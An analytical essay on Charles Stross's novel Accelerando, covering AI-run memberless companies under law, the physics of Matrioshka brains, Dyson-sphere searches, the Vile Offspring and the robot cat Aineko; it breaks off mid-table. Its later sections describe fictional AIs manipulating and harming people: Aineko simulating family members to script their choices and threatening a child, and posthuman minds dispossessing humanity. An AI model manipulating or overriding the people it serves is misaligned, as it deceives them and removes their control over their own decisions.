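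Legislatures have a harder job than judges because the law of the place where a company is registered governs how it is run, even when it trades elsewhere (American lawyers call this the internal affairs doctrine). One permissive state could therefore register memberless companies that operate in the others. In Cambridge University Press's *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations* (2021), Bayern adds that founders can choose from so many jurisdictions and methods that regulators would struggle to prevent such companies from being formed.

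Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, agrees that the device works and thinks it is dangerous. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he argues that companies controlled by software would succeed first and most in crime and terrorism, where having no human to arrest is an advantage. He also doubts that governments could regulate them, since American states compete to register companies and often don't know who controls them. His argument is a better objection to Bayern than the appeal to legal experience, because it does not depend on judges refusing to follow the statutes.

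### Laws and agents since 2022

Idaho ruled out legal personhood for AI in 2022, and in 2024 Utah barred its government bodies from granting or recognising it. Neither ban clearly covers a memberless company run by AI, because the company is the legal person and the AI is only its property. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, comes closer because it would stop AI systems from owning property or serving as a company's director, officer or manager. But a company registered in another state could argue that Ohio has no say in who manages it.

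Software can make a contract without being a legal person. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every American state has adopted, two programs can form a contract that binds the people or companies using them, even if no human reviewed the terms. In 2024, Air Canada suggested to a tribunal in British Columbia that its website's chatbot was responsible for its own mistakes, but the tribunal made the airline pay.

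Newer systems also require human approval. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, lets an AI agent spend money but attaches a signed record that a user authorised the purchase. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued entirely in writing, and a human arbitrator reviews and signs each award. A memberless company would leave a gap in both schemes, because its software could sign for the company without a human user's authorisation. Anyone the company cheated could collect whatever it still owned, and would then have to look for the founder who resigned.

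## Turning planets into computers: the Matrioshka brain

In the Amsterdam bar where he meets Franklin, Manfred complains that NASA still wants to send people to Mars, which he considers dead mass at the bottom of a gravity well. He would rather dismantle Mars and the moon and turn the pieces into computers. "If it isn't thinking, it isn't working," he says. He describes swarms of small processors orbiting the sun and exchanging data by laser, with each layer running on the waste heat of the layer inside it.

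This plan is carried out over the rest of the novel, though not for Manfred's benefit. Between scenes, Stross inserts short reports on the state of the solar system, which give the following timeline.

| Period | Computing power | Matter converted |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the century | About ten years short of 1 MIPS per gram | None beyond ordinary chips |
| Fourth decade | Over 1 MIPS per gram, with 10³³ MIPS in machines and 10²⁸ in human brains | Little beyond the processors surrounding the human population |
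| While Amber's starship is away | No figure | All of Mercury, with Venus next |
| Eighth decade | One gram can simulate all of a person's possible lives in minutes | More than half the available planetary mass inside the asteroid belt |

The order makes physical sense. Lifting every piece of Mercury out of the planet's own gravity takes about 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, which the sun emits in about 80 minutes. Earth would take about a week of the sun's output and Jupiter about 170 years, so Stross is right that the gas giants would take far longer than the rocky planets. The early stages would be slower than this, because the builders could use only the sunlight their collectors caught, and they would have to turn the first pieces of Mercury into collectors.

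On Venus, the builders wind superconducting loops around the equator to spin the planet faster, presumably so it is easier to take apart. The physicist Freeman Dyson described a similar method in the 1960s.

Only a tiny share of the solar system has been turned into computers by the eighth decade. The four inner planets and the moon hold less than half a per cent of the mass of all the planets, so half of their mass is about one part in 450 of the total. Earth alone accounts for slightly more than half of the inner system's mass, and people are still living on it, so "more than half" can be true only if "available" excludes Earth.

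### Bradbury's nested shells

Robert Bradbury, an American programmer and Extropian, came up with the design. It builds on Dyson's 1960 suggestion that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with enough orbiting structures to catch most of its light, now called a Dyson sphere. Bradbury's idea is usually dated to 1997, but he announced the name on 6 July 1999 in a mailing-list post, *M-Brains trump J-Brains* (Bradbury, 1999). He wrote that an idea needs a cool name to become popular, citing black holes as an example, and took his from Russian nesting dolls.

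Stross remembers writing "Lobsters" no later than early 1999, before Bradbury announced the name "Matrioshka brains", yet Manfred uses it in the story. Stross probably added the name in revision, unless it was already circulating.

Bradbury was arguing against the "Jupiter brain", a single computer the size of a planet. A solid object that size could not use all of a star's power without melting, and it would waste much of its energy pumping coolant through itself. Thin shells have more surface area from which to radiate heat. Bradbury expected a single shell to use about 30% of the star's energy, and a nest of shells to use 80 to 90%, because each would run on the previous one's waste heat. He estimated that the whole machine would have 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ times the thought capacity of the human population.

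Each shell would need its own kind of computronium, suited to its temperature. A later post, *Reversible computing & MBrains* (1999), lists titanium carbide, aluminium oxide, diamond and silicon among the candidates. Using many materials would let the builders use more of the planets' elements. Each shell would orbit as close to the star as it could without melting, to shorten the distance messages travel. The outermost would radiate at a temperature near that of deep space. Bradbury's longer manuscript, *Matrioshka Brains* (1999), also allows for versions without a star, if they have another large source of power.

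### How much thinking the sun can pay for

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that a computer must release at least kT ln 2 of heat for each bit it erases, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, that is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so a computer that used all of it at 300 K could erase at most about 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ bits a second.

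A colder computer can do more computation with the same energy. Erasing a bit at 30 K takes a tenth of the energy it takes at 300 K, so the sun can power ten times as many erasures. But a shell has to radiate away all the power it receives, and the power radiated by each square metre is proportional to the fourth power of the temperature. A shell at a tenth of the temperature therefore needs ten thousand times the area, and so a hundred times the radius. The table assumes a single complete shell that radiates only outwards.

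| Temperature | Bits erased per second | Radius (Earth's orbit = 1) | Time for light to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 4 × 10⁴⁶ | 0.15 | 2.6 minutes |
| 300 K | 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ | 1.7 | 29 minutes |
| 100 K | 4 × 10⁴⁷ | 15 | 4.3 hours |
| 30 K | 1.3 × 10⁴⁸ | 172 | 2 days |

For comparison, Neptune orbits at about 30 times Earth's distance from the sun.

The novel's figures exceed these limits. In the fourth decade, machines run at 10³³ MIPS, or 10³⁹ instructions a second. If each instruction erased a single bit at room temperature, the machines would give off about 2.9 × 10¹⁸ watts of heat, roughly 17 times the sunlight that reaches Earth. Most of these processors surround people, most of whom live on Earth, so the heat would boil the oceans decades before anyone dismantled the planet.

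The eighth-decade claim fails too. Sharing the sun's whole output among half the mass of the inner planets gives each gram about 0.06 watts, enough to erase roughly 2 × 10¹⁹ bits a second at 300 K. Moravec later estimated that matching a human brain would take about 10¹⁴ instructions a second. If each instruction again erases one bit, a gram would take about three hours to run a single eighty-year life. Stross has it running every possible life in minutes. He joins the processors by quantum entanglement, but that does not reduce the energy needed to erase a bit.

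A reversible computer avoids erasing information, so in principle it could use less energy than Landauer's minimum. It would still make errors, and correcting them means erasing information, which produces heat. The limit would then depend on the computer's error rate, and nobody knows how low a civilisation could push that.

### Whether nesting helps

Jason Wright, an astronomer at Pennsylvania State University, tested the design against thermodynamics. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, found little or no advantage in nesting the shells. For an ideal computer he derived the rate

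r = (4/3) × L / (kT ln 2) × (1 − T/T*)

where L is the star's power, T the shell's temperature and T* the star's. The last bracket is the Carnot efficiency, the largest fraction of the incoming energy that any engine working between the two temperatures can turn into work. The factor of 4/3 appears because radiation carries away more entropy for its energy than ordinary heat does. For a shell at 300 K around a star at 6,000 K, the two corrections raise the simple estimate by about a quarter.

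The formula also shows why an inner shell adds nothing. Multiplied out, it makes the rate proportional to 1/T − 1/T*. Suppose a shell at 1,000 K sits inside one at 300 K. The inner shell computes in proportion to 1/1,000 − 1/6,000 and the outer one in proportion to 1/300 − 1/1,000. In the sum, the 1/1,000 terms cancel, leaving exactly what the outer shell would have achieved alone. The inner shell only moves some of the computing to a different place, and it has to be built and steered. Wright found that with less than ideal engines, inner shells reduce the total.

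His analysis also weakens the case for large, cold shells. If a shell's thickness stays the same, its computing rate grows only as the fourth root of its mass, so doubling the mass adds about 19%. All the planets together have about 220 times the mass of the inner ones, but using them all would raise the rate less than fourfold, even if hydrogen and helium were good building materials. By this reckoning, dismantling Jupiter would add little computing power relative to its mass, and scarce material is best used in a small, hot structure near the star.

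Wright's result applies to computers at Landauer's limit, where an operation takes less energy at lower temperatures. But if a computer runs far above the limit and uses the same energy per operation at any temperature, each shell can reuse the same sunlight before passing it outwards. Five shells at 1,000, 300, 100, 30 and 10 K would together do internal work equal to 3.56 times the star's output. An infinite number of shells between the same temperatures would reach only about 5.4 times. Neither figure breaks the conservation of energy, because all the energy still leaves as heat.

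Bradbury's machine probably belongs in this exception. If a brain needs 10¹⁴ instructions a second, even his higher estimate for the whole machine comes to about 6 × 10³⁹ instructions a second, roughly twenty million times below the Landauer ceiling at 300 K. He was imagining fairly inefficient computers, for which nesting helps. The weakly godlike minds of *Accelerando* should be able to build more efficient ones, and they have less reason to build a Matrioshka brain as their computers improve.

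### The cost of distance

Messages take longer to cross a bigger shell. Light takes about 17 minutes to cross a sphere the size of Earth's orbit. To an upload running a million times faster than a brain, that feels like 32 years, and a reply takes as long again. A 30 K shell computes ten times as much as one at 300 K, but it is so much larger that a message takes two days to cross it.

How much this matters depends on what the shell is computing. Separate minds, each confined to a small region, would rarely need to send anything across the shell, but a single mind spread over all of it could not form a thought faster than its parts could exchange messages. Bradbury accepted that a compact Jupiter brain might be quicker for a limited set of problems, but recommended the Matrioshka design for the largest ones. In his design, most messages travel inwards, where the distances are shorter, while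 heat travels outwards.

Leaving the star altogether is far worse. To a mind running a million times faster than a human's, the 4.2 years that light takes to reach the nearest star would feel like 4.2 million. A large mind would also have trouble sending its data out. If it filled computers with the mass of Mercury and stored one bit for every million atoms, sending a full copy over a link carrying 10¹⁵ bits a second would take around 10²⁰ years, about ten billion times the present age of the universe. It could send a reduced copy, but it might not regard that as going itself.

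### Why nobody visits

Stross uses the Matrioshka brain to answer the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why a galaxy old enough to have produced many civilisations shows no sign of any. His civilisations turn their planets into computronium and then "stay near the core where the bandwidth is high and latency is low". One of the travellers compares moving a mind from such a civilisation through the alien routers to downloading a human into a fruit fly. Competitors inside the Matrioshka brain eventually replace the minds that built it.

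Bradbury later worked with Ćirković on an answer that sends the aliens in the other direction. *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* assumes that advanced civilisations care above all about processing information. Colder surroundings let them process more of it for the same energy, so they should drift towards the outer galaxy, where there is less starlight to warm them, until matter becomes too scarce. On this view, human astronomers have been looking in the wrong places. Distance keeps computers cold while closeness makes them fast, so a civilisation's choice would depend on whether it cared more about how much it could think or how quickly.

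A few exceptions would weaken both answers, because the galaxy would still fill up if almost every civilisation stayed at home but a few left and their descendants kept leaving. Ships travelling at 1% of the speed of light would take ten million years to cross the galaxy, or perhaps twenty million with stops to build more ships. Ćirković and Bradbury cite an estimate that the median Earth-like planet is 6.4 billion years old, almost two billion years older than Earth, which is enough extra time for nearly a hundred of the slower crossings. Dyson's own rule for thinking about aliens was that one society in a million might feel driven to attempt any project that physics permits, however crazy.

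*Accelerando* has several of these exceptions. The lobsters leave, Amber's crew leave in their tiny starship, and somebody built the routers. Delay and limited bandwidth discourage large, fast minds from travelling, but small minds can go easily enough. A large mind could also stay at home and send simple machines that are not affected by the delay.

The best reply is that settlers might also come to prefer staying at home. If each colony founds fewer than one new colony on average, the chain of settlements eventually ends. The preference for the core must therefore be common in the original civilisation and also return in each colony, even though the colony's founders did not share it. Stross gives no reason why it should return, although a colony that built its own Matrioshka brain would face the same delays as the civilisation it left.

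### Looking for the heat

The novel's answer does not explain why we see no other civilisations, even if none of them travel. A Matrioshka brain must give off as much power as its star, and at 300 K most of that power is infrared light. If civilisations usually end up inside such structures, the sky should contain stars that are faint in visible light and unusually bright in the infrared.

The largest recent effort to find them is Project Hephaistos, based at Uppsala University in Sweden. Its first paper, *Project Hephaistos I* (2022), set limits on how common structures at 100 to 1,000 K that capture at least a tenth of their star's light could be, out to about 16,000 light years. The limits were weak unless the structure covered nearly the whole star, because dust around young stars produces the same infrared glow. Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues then searched about five million stars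 and, in *Project Hephaistos* (2024), singled out seven small red ones that gave off more infrared light than expected and showed no obvious sign of being young.

The James Webb Space Telescope observed two of the seven in the summer of 2025. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, found that the extra infrared light came from a distant galaxy about one arcsecond from each star. In one case, the star contributed only about 2% of the light at a wavelength of 15 micrometres. A Dyson sphere matching the original data would have been at most a hundredth of an arcsecond across, too small for the telescope to separate from its star, so light seen an arcsecond away could not have come from one.

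WISE, the infrared satellite behind the original search, had blurred each star and galaxy together, because its images smear a point of light over 6 arcseconds at one of the relevant wavelengths and 12 at the other. The 2024 team had considered this possibility and thought it could explain only a few of their candidates. They estimated a chance of about 1 in 80,000 that a suitable galaxy lay close enough to a given star, which gives two or three chance alignments among the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at those wavelengths. But a background galaxy can be the reason WISE detected a star at all, so the chance of an alignment was not independent of the number of stars detected. Applying the same chance to all five million stars gives about 60 alignments, although Zackrisson and colleagues regard that as unrealistic too, since other checks would have caught many of them.

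The five remaining candidates are not very promising. Astronomers have found radio sources close to several of the original seven, which suggests active galaxies behind them. In a separate analysis, the infrared light from most of the seven was slightly off-centre from the star. Zackrisson and colleagues think it entirely possible that faint, dusty galaxies explain them all.

This is some evidence against the novel's answer, but not much, because the search was designed for partial structures. It started from stars in the catalogue of Gaia, a European satellite that measures visible light, so it could have missed a finished Matrioshka brain, which might let no visible light out. An outer shell at 30 K would shine mostly at around 100 micrometres, far beyond the 22 micrometres that WISE could reach. If Wright is correct that builders should prefer small, hot structures, those structures will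 be easier to find than Bradbury's cold ones. PRIMA, a space telescope proposed for the 2030s, would take sharper images at wavelengths of 24 to 45 micrometres, which would help find shells at around 100 K.

The number of stars is also small compared with the Milky Way's total of at least 100 billion. Even a perfect search that found nothing around five million typical stars would still allow for up to about 60,000 Matrioshka brains in the galaxy.

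## The Vile Offspring and the loss of the inner solar system

"The Vile Offspring" is the humans' name in *Accelerando* for the minds that build the sun's Matrioshka brain. Pamela coins it in the seventh chapter, at a family party on Saturn. She complains that the extropians called posthumans "mind children", the title of a Moravec book, and thinks her name suits them better. She compares their treatment of people to ethnic cleansing, saying that they crowd those they consider worthless into a ghetto with too little of everything, then decide it is cheaper to shoot them than to feed them.

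Stross gives the Offspring two kinds of ancestor, companies and uploaded people. He blames humanity's displacement in the sixth decade of the century on "an attack of self-aware corporations", which grew out of business law and neural computing. Hundreds of millions of people have also uploaded by then. Amber's son Sirhan explains that most of them gained little because they still thought like people, which was of little use in Economics 2.0, even though they could copy themselves and run faster than real time. An upload who adds enough extensions to compete loses the continuous thread of experience and ends up as a log of bids and requests between software agents.

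Gianni Vittoria, now over a hundred and living in a cloned young body, says the posthumans were never really human. His description fits the companies better than the altered uploads, but the two are now hard to tell apart. The bailiffs who pursue Amber for her other self's debts are limited liability companies that have absorbed much human behaviour. They send a video of a slurring pirate in an old Soyuz capsule, although their ship has just braked at ninety times Earth's gravity for nearly half a minute, which would have killed a human pilot.

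The name "Vile Offspring" also covers several generations of minds. Those of the ninth decade are less openly hostile than those of the fifties and seventies, but much more alien.

### Earth's last decades

In the eighth decade, the Offspring are dismantling Mercury, Venus, Mars and the moon, but Earth is still intact. The World Health Organization is fighting outbreaks of runaway self-replicating machines and dragons. About ten years later, the half-built shells have darkened the sky, and plants are dying for lack of light. Most people with bodies still live on Earth, but about six million have moved to Saturn, where Brussels now stands next to the Boston Museum of Science. The rest of Earth's surface will eventually be copied there, and then the Offspring will core the planet.

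Competition for matter explains most of this. Earth contains silicon and rare elements that, in the Offspring's view, humans use poorly. Amber attributes no feeling to the process, saying that sufficiently complex systems for allocating resources will reallocate anyone who fails to get out of the way.

The Vile Offspring leave Earth until last, although it is the richest source of matter in the inner solar system. A competitor that wanted only matter would not have waited so long. The Offspring also transmit simulated people to Saturn when they could delete them. The best evidence of malice is Pamela's account of the early years, when people starved among plenty and underwent forced conversions. She lived through that period, but she is also the most embittered person in the book. By the ninth decade, the Offspring seem more indifferent than hateful, though they also have a curiosity about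 humans that nobody on Saturn understands.

### The people who remember dying

That curiosity produces the refugees who cause Saturn the most trouble. They wake in pods on a plain, often with a memory of dying, and an official guide tells them that the memory is false because they have never been alive before. The Offspring worked out a historical person's probable genome from the descendants of relatives, then adjusted a simulated mind until it produced that person's writings. The novel calls such people resimulated. A few arrivals really are the people they remember being, including Manfred, who has spent about twenty years as a flock of pigeons.

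The resimulated include Victorians, Oxford philosophers and a frightened pulp writer from Rhode Island called Howard, evidently H. P. Lovecraft. They arrive with gaps in their memories, as expected, because published work and diaries contain far too little information to reconstruct a brain. The Offspring must have invented whatever the records left out.

The guide treats the resimulated as new people. They have no moral right to the identity they remember and cannot claim the original's property or descendants, but they are free and may become citizens. The guide also requires anyone who suspects that they are a fictional character to report to the city at once.

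Nobody knows why the Offspring make these people or why they send them away. The guide lists historical study, entertainment, revenge and "economic forgery" as possibilities. Elsewhere Stross describes the Offspring as exploring every possible human experience from the inside, which would explain the simulations but not the deportations. Forgery is plausible because alien companies in the sixth chapter use conscious minds as money. In an economy like that, a convincing fake Victorian would be counterfeit currency, and the people sent to Saturn might be failed forgeries, though Stross never confirms this.

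Rita, a historian on Amber's campaign team, wonders whether the Offspring have another motive, which is to rig Saturn's election by flooding it with voters.

### A brain without its builders

Amber has already seen a possible future for the solar system in the sixth chapter, when she and her crew pass through the alien router and arrive in a Matrioshka brain about half a light-hour across. It has four hundred times the mass of Earth, nearly as much as all the sun's planets together. It lies a third of a light year from a pair of stars and draws its power from lasers the size of Jupiter. An old chatbot claims that the brain has outlived its original star.

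Amber wakes alone in a stone room, where a translucent copy of herself offers her breakfast. The "ghost" tells her that she has been dead for nearly a third of a million years, that she is eighty thousand light years away and that humanity is extinct. It wants her to kill a monster. In fact, the crew are about sixteen light years from Earth and have been there for minutes. The monster is Aineko, the family's robot cat, which has resisted capture. The ghost represents a group of companies that "banked" the crew on arrival as a stake in future trades.

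The brain's builders are gone. Self-running companies reproduce inside it, and scavengers such as the Wunch, aliens who take over other people's bodies, pick through what is left. Anyone who arrives through the router becomes currency, as Amber's crew did.

The crew escape by fraud. Sadeq, the imam who once judged Amber's case, has been trapped in a fake paradise full of mindless women. He rebuilds it as an Iranian city of the 2020s, full of equally mindless people, and the crew persuade the Wunch to move into the bodies. Amber then sells the city to the ghost as a whole human civilisation in return for passage home. The fraud works because the buyers want minds to trade and don't care about talking to them.

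On the way home, Pierre and Amber guess at what happened to the builders. The builders may have tried to dismantle their companies before the companies spent them, or they may have sold their own minds to pay for luxuries from the galactic network. Both call this speculation. By the next chapter, Amber tells her family that being wiped out by its own economy is a standard stage in a civilisation's life, like a star swelling into a red giant.

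One ruin is weak evidence for that conclusion. Some of the crew explored it for years of subjective time and established only that they had met nobody much more complex than themselves. The builders might have left, or they might still live behind the brain's firewall, where visitors cannot go. Amber herself allows for exceptions, because somebody built the routers and she believes that a group of minds in the halo of the Andromeda galaxy also survived. Her stronger evidence comes from home, where the same replacement is under way and she can compare its stages.

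### A fraud that breeds

The crew bring back a passenger called the Slug. It looks like a two-metre mollusc in a white lace exoskeleton, but it is a company in default, disguised as an extinct alien to hide from its creditors. It asks Pierre whether companies that own themselves can sign contracts where he comes from. When he offers it a contract, it expects a merger in which the two sides swap shares and genetic material, and Pierre objects that the contract has nothing to do with sex.

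Amber describes the Slug's business as a pyramid scheme crossed with a 419 scam, a fraud in which the victim pays a fee to release a nonexistent fortune. Most of the companies around the ruin know the trick, so the Slug needs new victims. In exchange for passage, it hacks the router so that a distant star's light drives the crew's ship home.

The Slug's victims are the bailiffs, who want Aineko because they think the cat holds something valuable. By then Aineko has moved into an orang-utan, and the Slug is living in the old cat body. Pamela steals a Mercury space capsule from the museum, carries the false cat away from the city and gives it to the bailiffs. She dies in the explosion that follows, but the Slug has already escaped through the bailiffs' communications link. Amber allows it 64 doublings, which would turn one copy into about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and Aineko predicts a market bubble and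 crash within twelve hours.

The revenge is fitting because a system built to find profitable offers is vulnerable to one designed to look profitable. The benefit to humans is doubtful, however. Economics 2.0 survives but mutates in what Stross calls a survivalist arms race, and the minds that emerge from it are darkening Earth's sky a decade later. Stross doesn't say that the Slug made them stranger, but a plague that kills the credulous would tend to leave survivors who are harder to deal with.

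The people on Saturn learn from this and forbid anyone to form a limited liability company. Their official guide also warns newcomers against signing contracts with anything that runs Economics 2.0.

### To leave or to stay

Amber runs for the Saturn assembly as an accelerationista. Her faction wants to declare an emergency, build a starship fleet, upload everybody and settle around an uninhabited brown dwarf. Their opponents, the time-binders, want to stay on Saturn as long as possible and then retreat in stages to small habitats in the Kuiper belt, the region of icy bodies beyond Neptune.

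The factions disagree about how dangerous the Offspring are and how much time is left. Amber estimates that Saturn has at most a billion seconds (about 32 years) left, but the festival planet's inhabitants are preparing for a jubilee of almost twenty Saturn years (nearly six centuries) before the demolition.

Lifting all of Saturn out of its own gravity would take as much energy as the sun puts out in about 18 years, so Amber's deadline is possible if the Offspring can spare that much power. But the planet is mostly hydrogen and helium, which are poor materials for computers, and Stross writes that it is useful only as a store of fusion fuel for the distant future. A time-binder could reasonably argue that the Offspring have little reason to come. An accelerationista could answer that the rock and ice deep inside Saturn probably outweigh the inner planets several times.

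Manfred has come back from living as a flock of pigeons to warn his daughter that leaving is also dangerous, because the refugees would take the problem with them. He expects people who can upload and improve themselves to produce another singularity within a couple of billion seconds of their arrival, or about 63 years. He thinks they would no longer be human if they gave up the abilities that lead to one. He is just as harsh about the time-binders' plan, because nobody in a habitat half a light year from anywhere could easily get away if the neighbours decided to reinvent Stalinism.

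Manfred's objection to leaving is weaker than it sounds, because he is really arguing that flight cannot be a permanent solution, and the accelerationistas do not need a permanent one. Sixty-three years is a long time for people who might otherwise have 32, and they could use it to move again. A second singularity among a few million refugees might also go differently from the first, since the refugees know what to look for and already ban companies.

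The campaign does not reflect well on democracy. Amber plans to canvass the whole electorate at once by sending out partial copies of herself, with no more than a few thousand voters seeing any one outfit. About a thousand resimulated people arrive every day, and she expects nearly twice that rate by polling day. She worries that if she starts too early, a quarter of the voters will not know what the election is about. With six million residents, that many newcomers would take roughly three to five years to arrive, so she must be planning a very long campaign. Manfred, who once fought for every sapient being's right to vote, now finds the idea that all people matter equally "frighteningly obsolescent".

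Amber loses the election. Her agent, Annette, had warned that the swing voters were timid and shocked by the future. Some of them remember gaslight, and Amber's plan to scan them all and launch them into space asks a lot of them. The time-binders also had the better short-term offer, since food, housing and monster trucks are free on Saturn.

The lobsters then make the vote matter less by offering to take uploads aboard their large ships if the humans agree to explore and map the router network. Manfred once got the lobsters away from humans by finding them a job in space, and now they do much the same for his family. Their offer also avoids the flaw in both parties' programmes, that one majority had to decide for everybody. People who want to stay can stay, and an upload can both stay and go.

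### Are they worthy heirs?

Moravec would have objected to Pamela's insult, because in *Mind Children* he expected intelligent machines to replace humans and welcomed it. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith had proposed that life began in clay crystals, and that carbon-based molecules, at first only useful to the crystals, later took over. Moravec thought culture was now taking over from genes in the same way. Machines would carry on human knowledge and ambitions in bodies better suited to them, and their makers could retire as parents do.

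In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave reasons to doubt that competition would produce children of that kind. If uploads could copy themselves cheaply, their numbers would grow until most earned only enough to pay for their hardware. Any upload that spent resources on play, friendship or art would then have fewer copies than one that only worked. Worse, uploads might find it cheaper to hire standard software for one mental task after another. The result could be a society more intelligent than ours but without any conscious members.

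Sirhan describes almost the same scenario when he explains Economics 2.0 in a story that *Asimov's* published in December 2003. But Stross leaves it unclear whether the Offspring have reached the end of the process. In one passage he calls Matrioshka brains the pinnacles of sentient civilisation, while Amber calls the things she found in the alien ruin "postconscious". Minds that explore every possible human experience from the inside would presumably have to be conscious.

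If the Vile Offspring are not conscious, Moravec's case for succession fails, because beings that feel nothing cannot be humanity's heirs. If they are conscious, their lives may be at least as rich as those they replace, and calling them vile because they are strange looks like prejudice. That still wouldn't excuse what they do to Earth. Successors may surpass humans and inherit the planet, but they have no right to dismantle it while humans still live there. Descendants can be worth having and still treat their ancestors badly, so their worth alone cannot justify succession.

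Pamela refuses treatment for ageing because she believes the old have a duty to make way for the new. Moravec makes a similar argument about the whole human species, but she can consistently reject it while accepting her own duty as an individual. An old woman who makes way for her grandson leaves behind somebody who remembers her, whereas Sirhan expects to have to trade with minds that barely remember humans.

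Bostrom's argument also has a weak point, because selection does not remove people who enjoy themselves unless they must keep competing to survive. Somebody with secure property could live on savings indefinitely while harder workers multiplied elsewhere. This is impossible in the novel, where nobody's property is secure against the bailiffs. Bostrom proposed a singleton, a single agent with final control over its whole domain, which could forbid the most destructive forms of competition. Saturn's ban on companies is a small example of such a rule, but it does not bind the Offspring.

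### How optimistic the novel is

Many readers have found *Accelerando* exhilarating. In May 2026 Stross, posting as cstross, wrote on Hacker News that nobody should call the book optimistic about technology. One reader replied that its attention to problems such as latency had made it "a very tangible and possible future". Another said, apparently joking, that just reading an encyclopedia article about it had given them an existential crisis.

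Stross had made the same complaint in notes on the novel that he posted on his blog in May 2013, writing that horrible things happen in the background of "what looks like a Panglossian techno-optimist novel". Most of humanity dies, he explained, and the Vile Offspring then bring people back in mutilated form. This is broadly right, but two details don't quite match the text. According to the guide on Saturn, the resimulated all predate the singularity or know nothing of it. They are mostly imitations of people who died long before the Offspring existed, not the victims brought back. Also, billions of people are still living on Earth under a failing sky in the eighth chapter. They die later, out of the reader's sight, which may be why so many readers overlook their deaths.

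The last chapter is gentler than either of Stross's summaries. It takes place centuries later in habitats around the brown dwarf that Amber's crew first visited. The refugees there have bodies, air and children, including a young copy of Manfred, and have learned enough from the router to build their own network. The book treats an upload such as Amber as the same person, so by its standards the refugees are surviving humans. They escaped because the lobsters owed Manfred a favor. Because they are only a tiny remnant, the ending is hopeful for the Macx family and the people who left with them but terrible for nearly everybody else.

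Extinction, the word cstross used in 2026, therefore needs a further assumption. One possibility is that copying a person does not count as survival, which would make everyone in the last chapter a replica. Another is that the whole novel is the recollection of Aineko, the robot cat. The 2013 notes describe Aineko as the book's narrative perspective, and in the seventh chapter Sirhan plans a history of three generations of his family with the cat as its offstage viewpoint, which also describes *Accelerando* fairly well. Aineko could then be the "something arguably not alive" in which humanity survives as a memory. The text allows that reading but does not require it, because a narrator can remember people who are still alive.

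## Aineko, the robot cat that manipulates a family

When Manfred reaches his Amsterdam hotel in the first chapter of *Accelerando*, he unpacks his robot cat, Aineko, puts a fresh set of batteries on to charge, locks up his private keys and goes to a party. At this point Stross treats the cat as one more gadget. By the last chapter, Aineko can predict what any member of Manfred's family will say, and claims to have caused his divorce.

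*Survivor*, the last chapter (Stross, 2005), explains how the change began. Aineko was a third-generation descendant of a line of luxury Japanese companion robots. Manfred loved it and kept upgrading it by moving its trainable neural network into new bodies with more room for expansion. Pamela hacked it each time, having realised that the quickest way to a man's heart was through whatever he loved. Manfred kept the cat after the divorce, but it went on returning Pamela's calls. Pamela was therefore using Aineko to manipulate Manfred, apparently long before it manipulated either of them, though she later fears that it had already started.

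In the third chapter, Aineko begins its own study of encrypted signals from outside the solar system. The decoded message mentions a router, and Amber plans her voyage to find it. By then the cat is her companion. At eleven, she thinks its certainty gave her the strength to break away from her mother. When a thief in Hong Kong snatches it from her bag, she tells the police she has lost a Hello Kitty so they won't find out what it really is. They return it in a wet cardboard box, and it asks what took her so long.

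On the starship, Aineko is software like the rest of the crew, so it can mock a drunken Pierre while another copy of it talks to Amber. In the sixth chapter, the alien companies send Amber to kill Aineko. By then the cat is loose in a region that uses about a thousandth of a Matrioshka brain's capacity, and it has taken over most of that capacity.

The companies have blocked Amber's memory of the cat, so she perceives it only as a talking blind spot on the ground. The cat offers to repair her mind if she lets it in. She refuses, which is sensible, since a hostile program would make the same offer. Aineko then exposes the companies' lies, but it has its own reason to help, because it doesn't want to become currency either.

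After the return to Saturn, Aineko negotiates the first refugee settlements around the brown dwarf and then disappears into the router network with a copy of Manfred. When it comes back in the last chapter, Sirhan and his wife Rita are raising a seven-year-old clone of Manfred called Manni.

### How the control works

Pamela compares a posthuman to a cat stalking a mouse. The cat does better if it can simulate the mouse and guess which way the mouse will run. People simulate one another too, but they often get it wrong. A posthuman can run a model of a person that is as detailed as the original, and Aineko had years of access to the electronic memories that the Macxes wore or had implanted.

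Aineko tells Sirhan that its model of human consciousness is complete, and that he might suspect it of using a Turing oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions no ordinary computer can settle, such as whether a given program will ever stop. Aineko wouldn't need an oracle to predict how Sirhan will react to a remark. It could run a copy of him at high speed, try a hundred remarks on the copy and use the one that works best. Because uploading works in the novel, this takes only computing power and an up-to-date copy. The prediction would get worse as the real Sirhan met people and events that the copy did not, so Aineko could control a conversation much more easily than a marriage. But as a pet living in the house, it can keep correcting its model.

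The cat's body also gives it a reason to be there. Rita recognises it as the avatar of something enormous, but the children want to play with it. Aineko first offers Manni a story if he will take it to his father, then threatens to rip his face off, then purrs around his ankles. Manni can tell that it is manipulating him and screams for his mother. "Mom will do," says the cat, which wanted to reach the adults and can do so through his refusal as well as through his help.

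Aineko handles Sirhan similarly. It says it has come for the boy, although it needs the adult Manfred, and then admits that it wanted to provoke Sirhan's protective anger early, before that anger could disrupt a more delicate conversation. Sirhan knows the cat usually scripts its dealings with people so that they do what it wants and think it was their own idea, but he still can't find a response it hasn't prepared for.

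The neatest example involves the temple of history, which stores recordings of the dead. Aineko wants a fresh copy of Manfred from the temple but cannot steal one. Sirhan happens to be there, talking to Manfred's recorded ghost, when Rita's alarm reaches him. He says that Manfred's cat has turned up, then rushes home. The ghost is curious and chooses to come back to life, so Manfred walks out of the vault by himself. Pamela calls it "quite a day for huge coincidences", but Stross never confirms that Aineko planned it.

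### What it did and what the family suspects

The characters learn most of this late and from unreliable witnesses. The last chapter supports some of the interventions below much better than others.

| Intervention | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Turned Amber's affections from Sirhan's father towards another man | Stross writes that Sirhan "knows" it |
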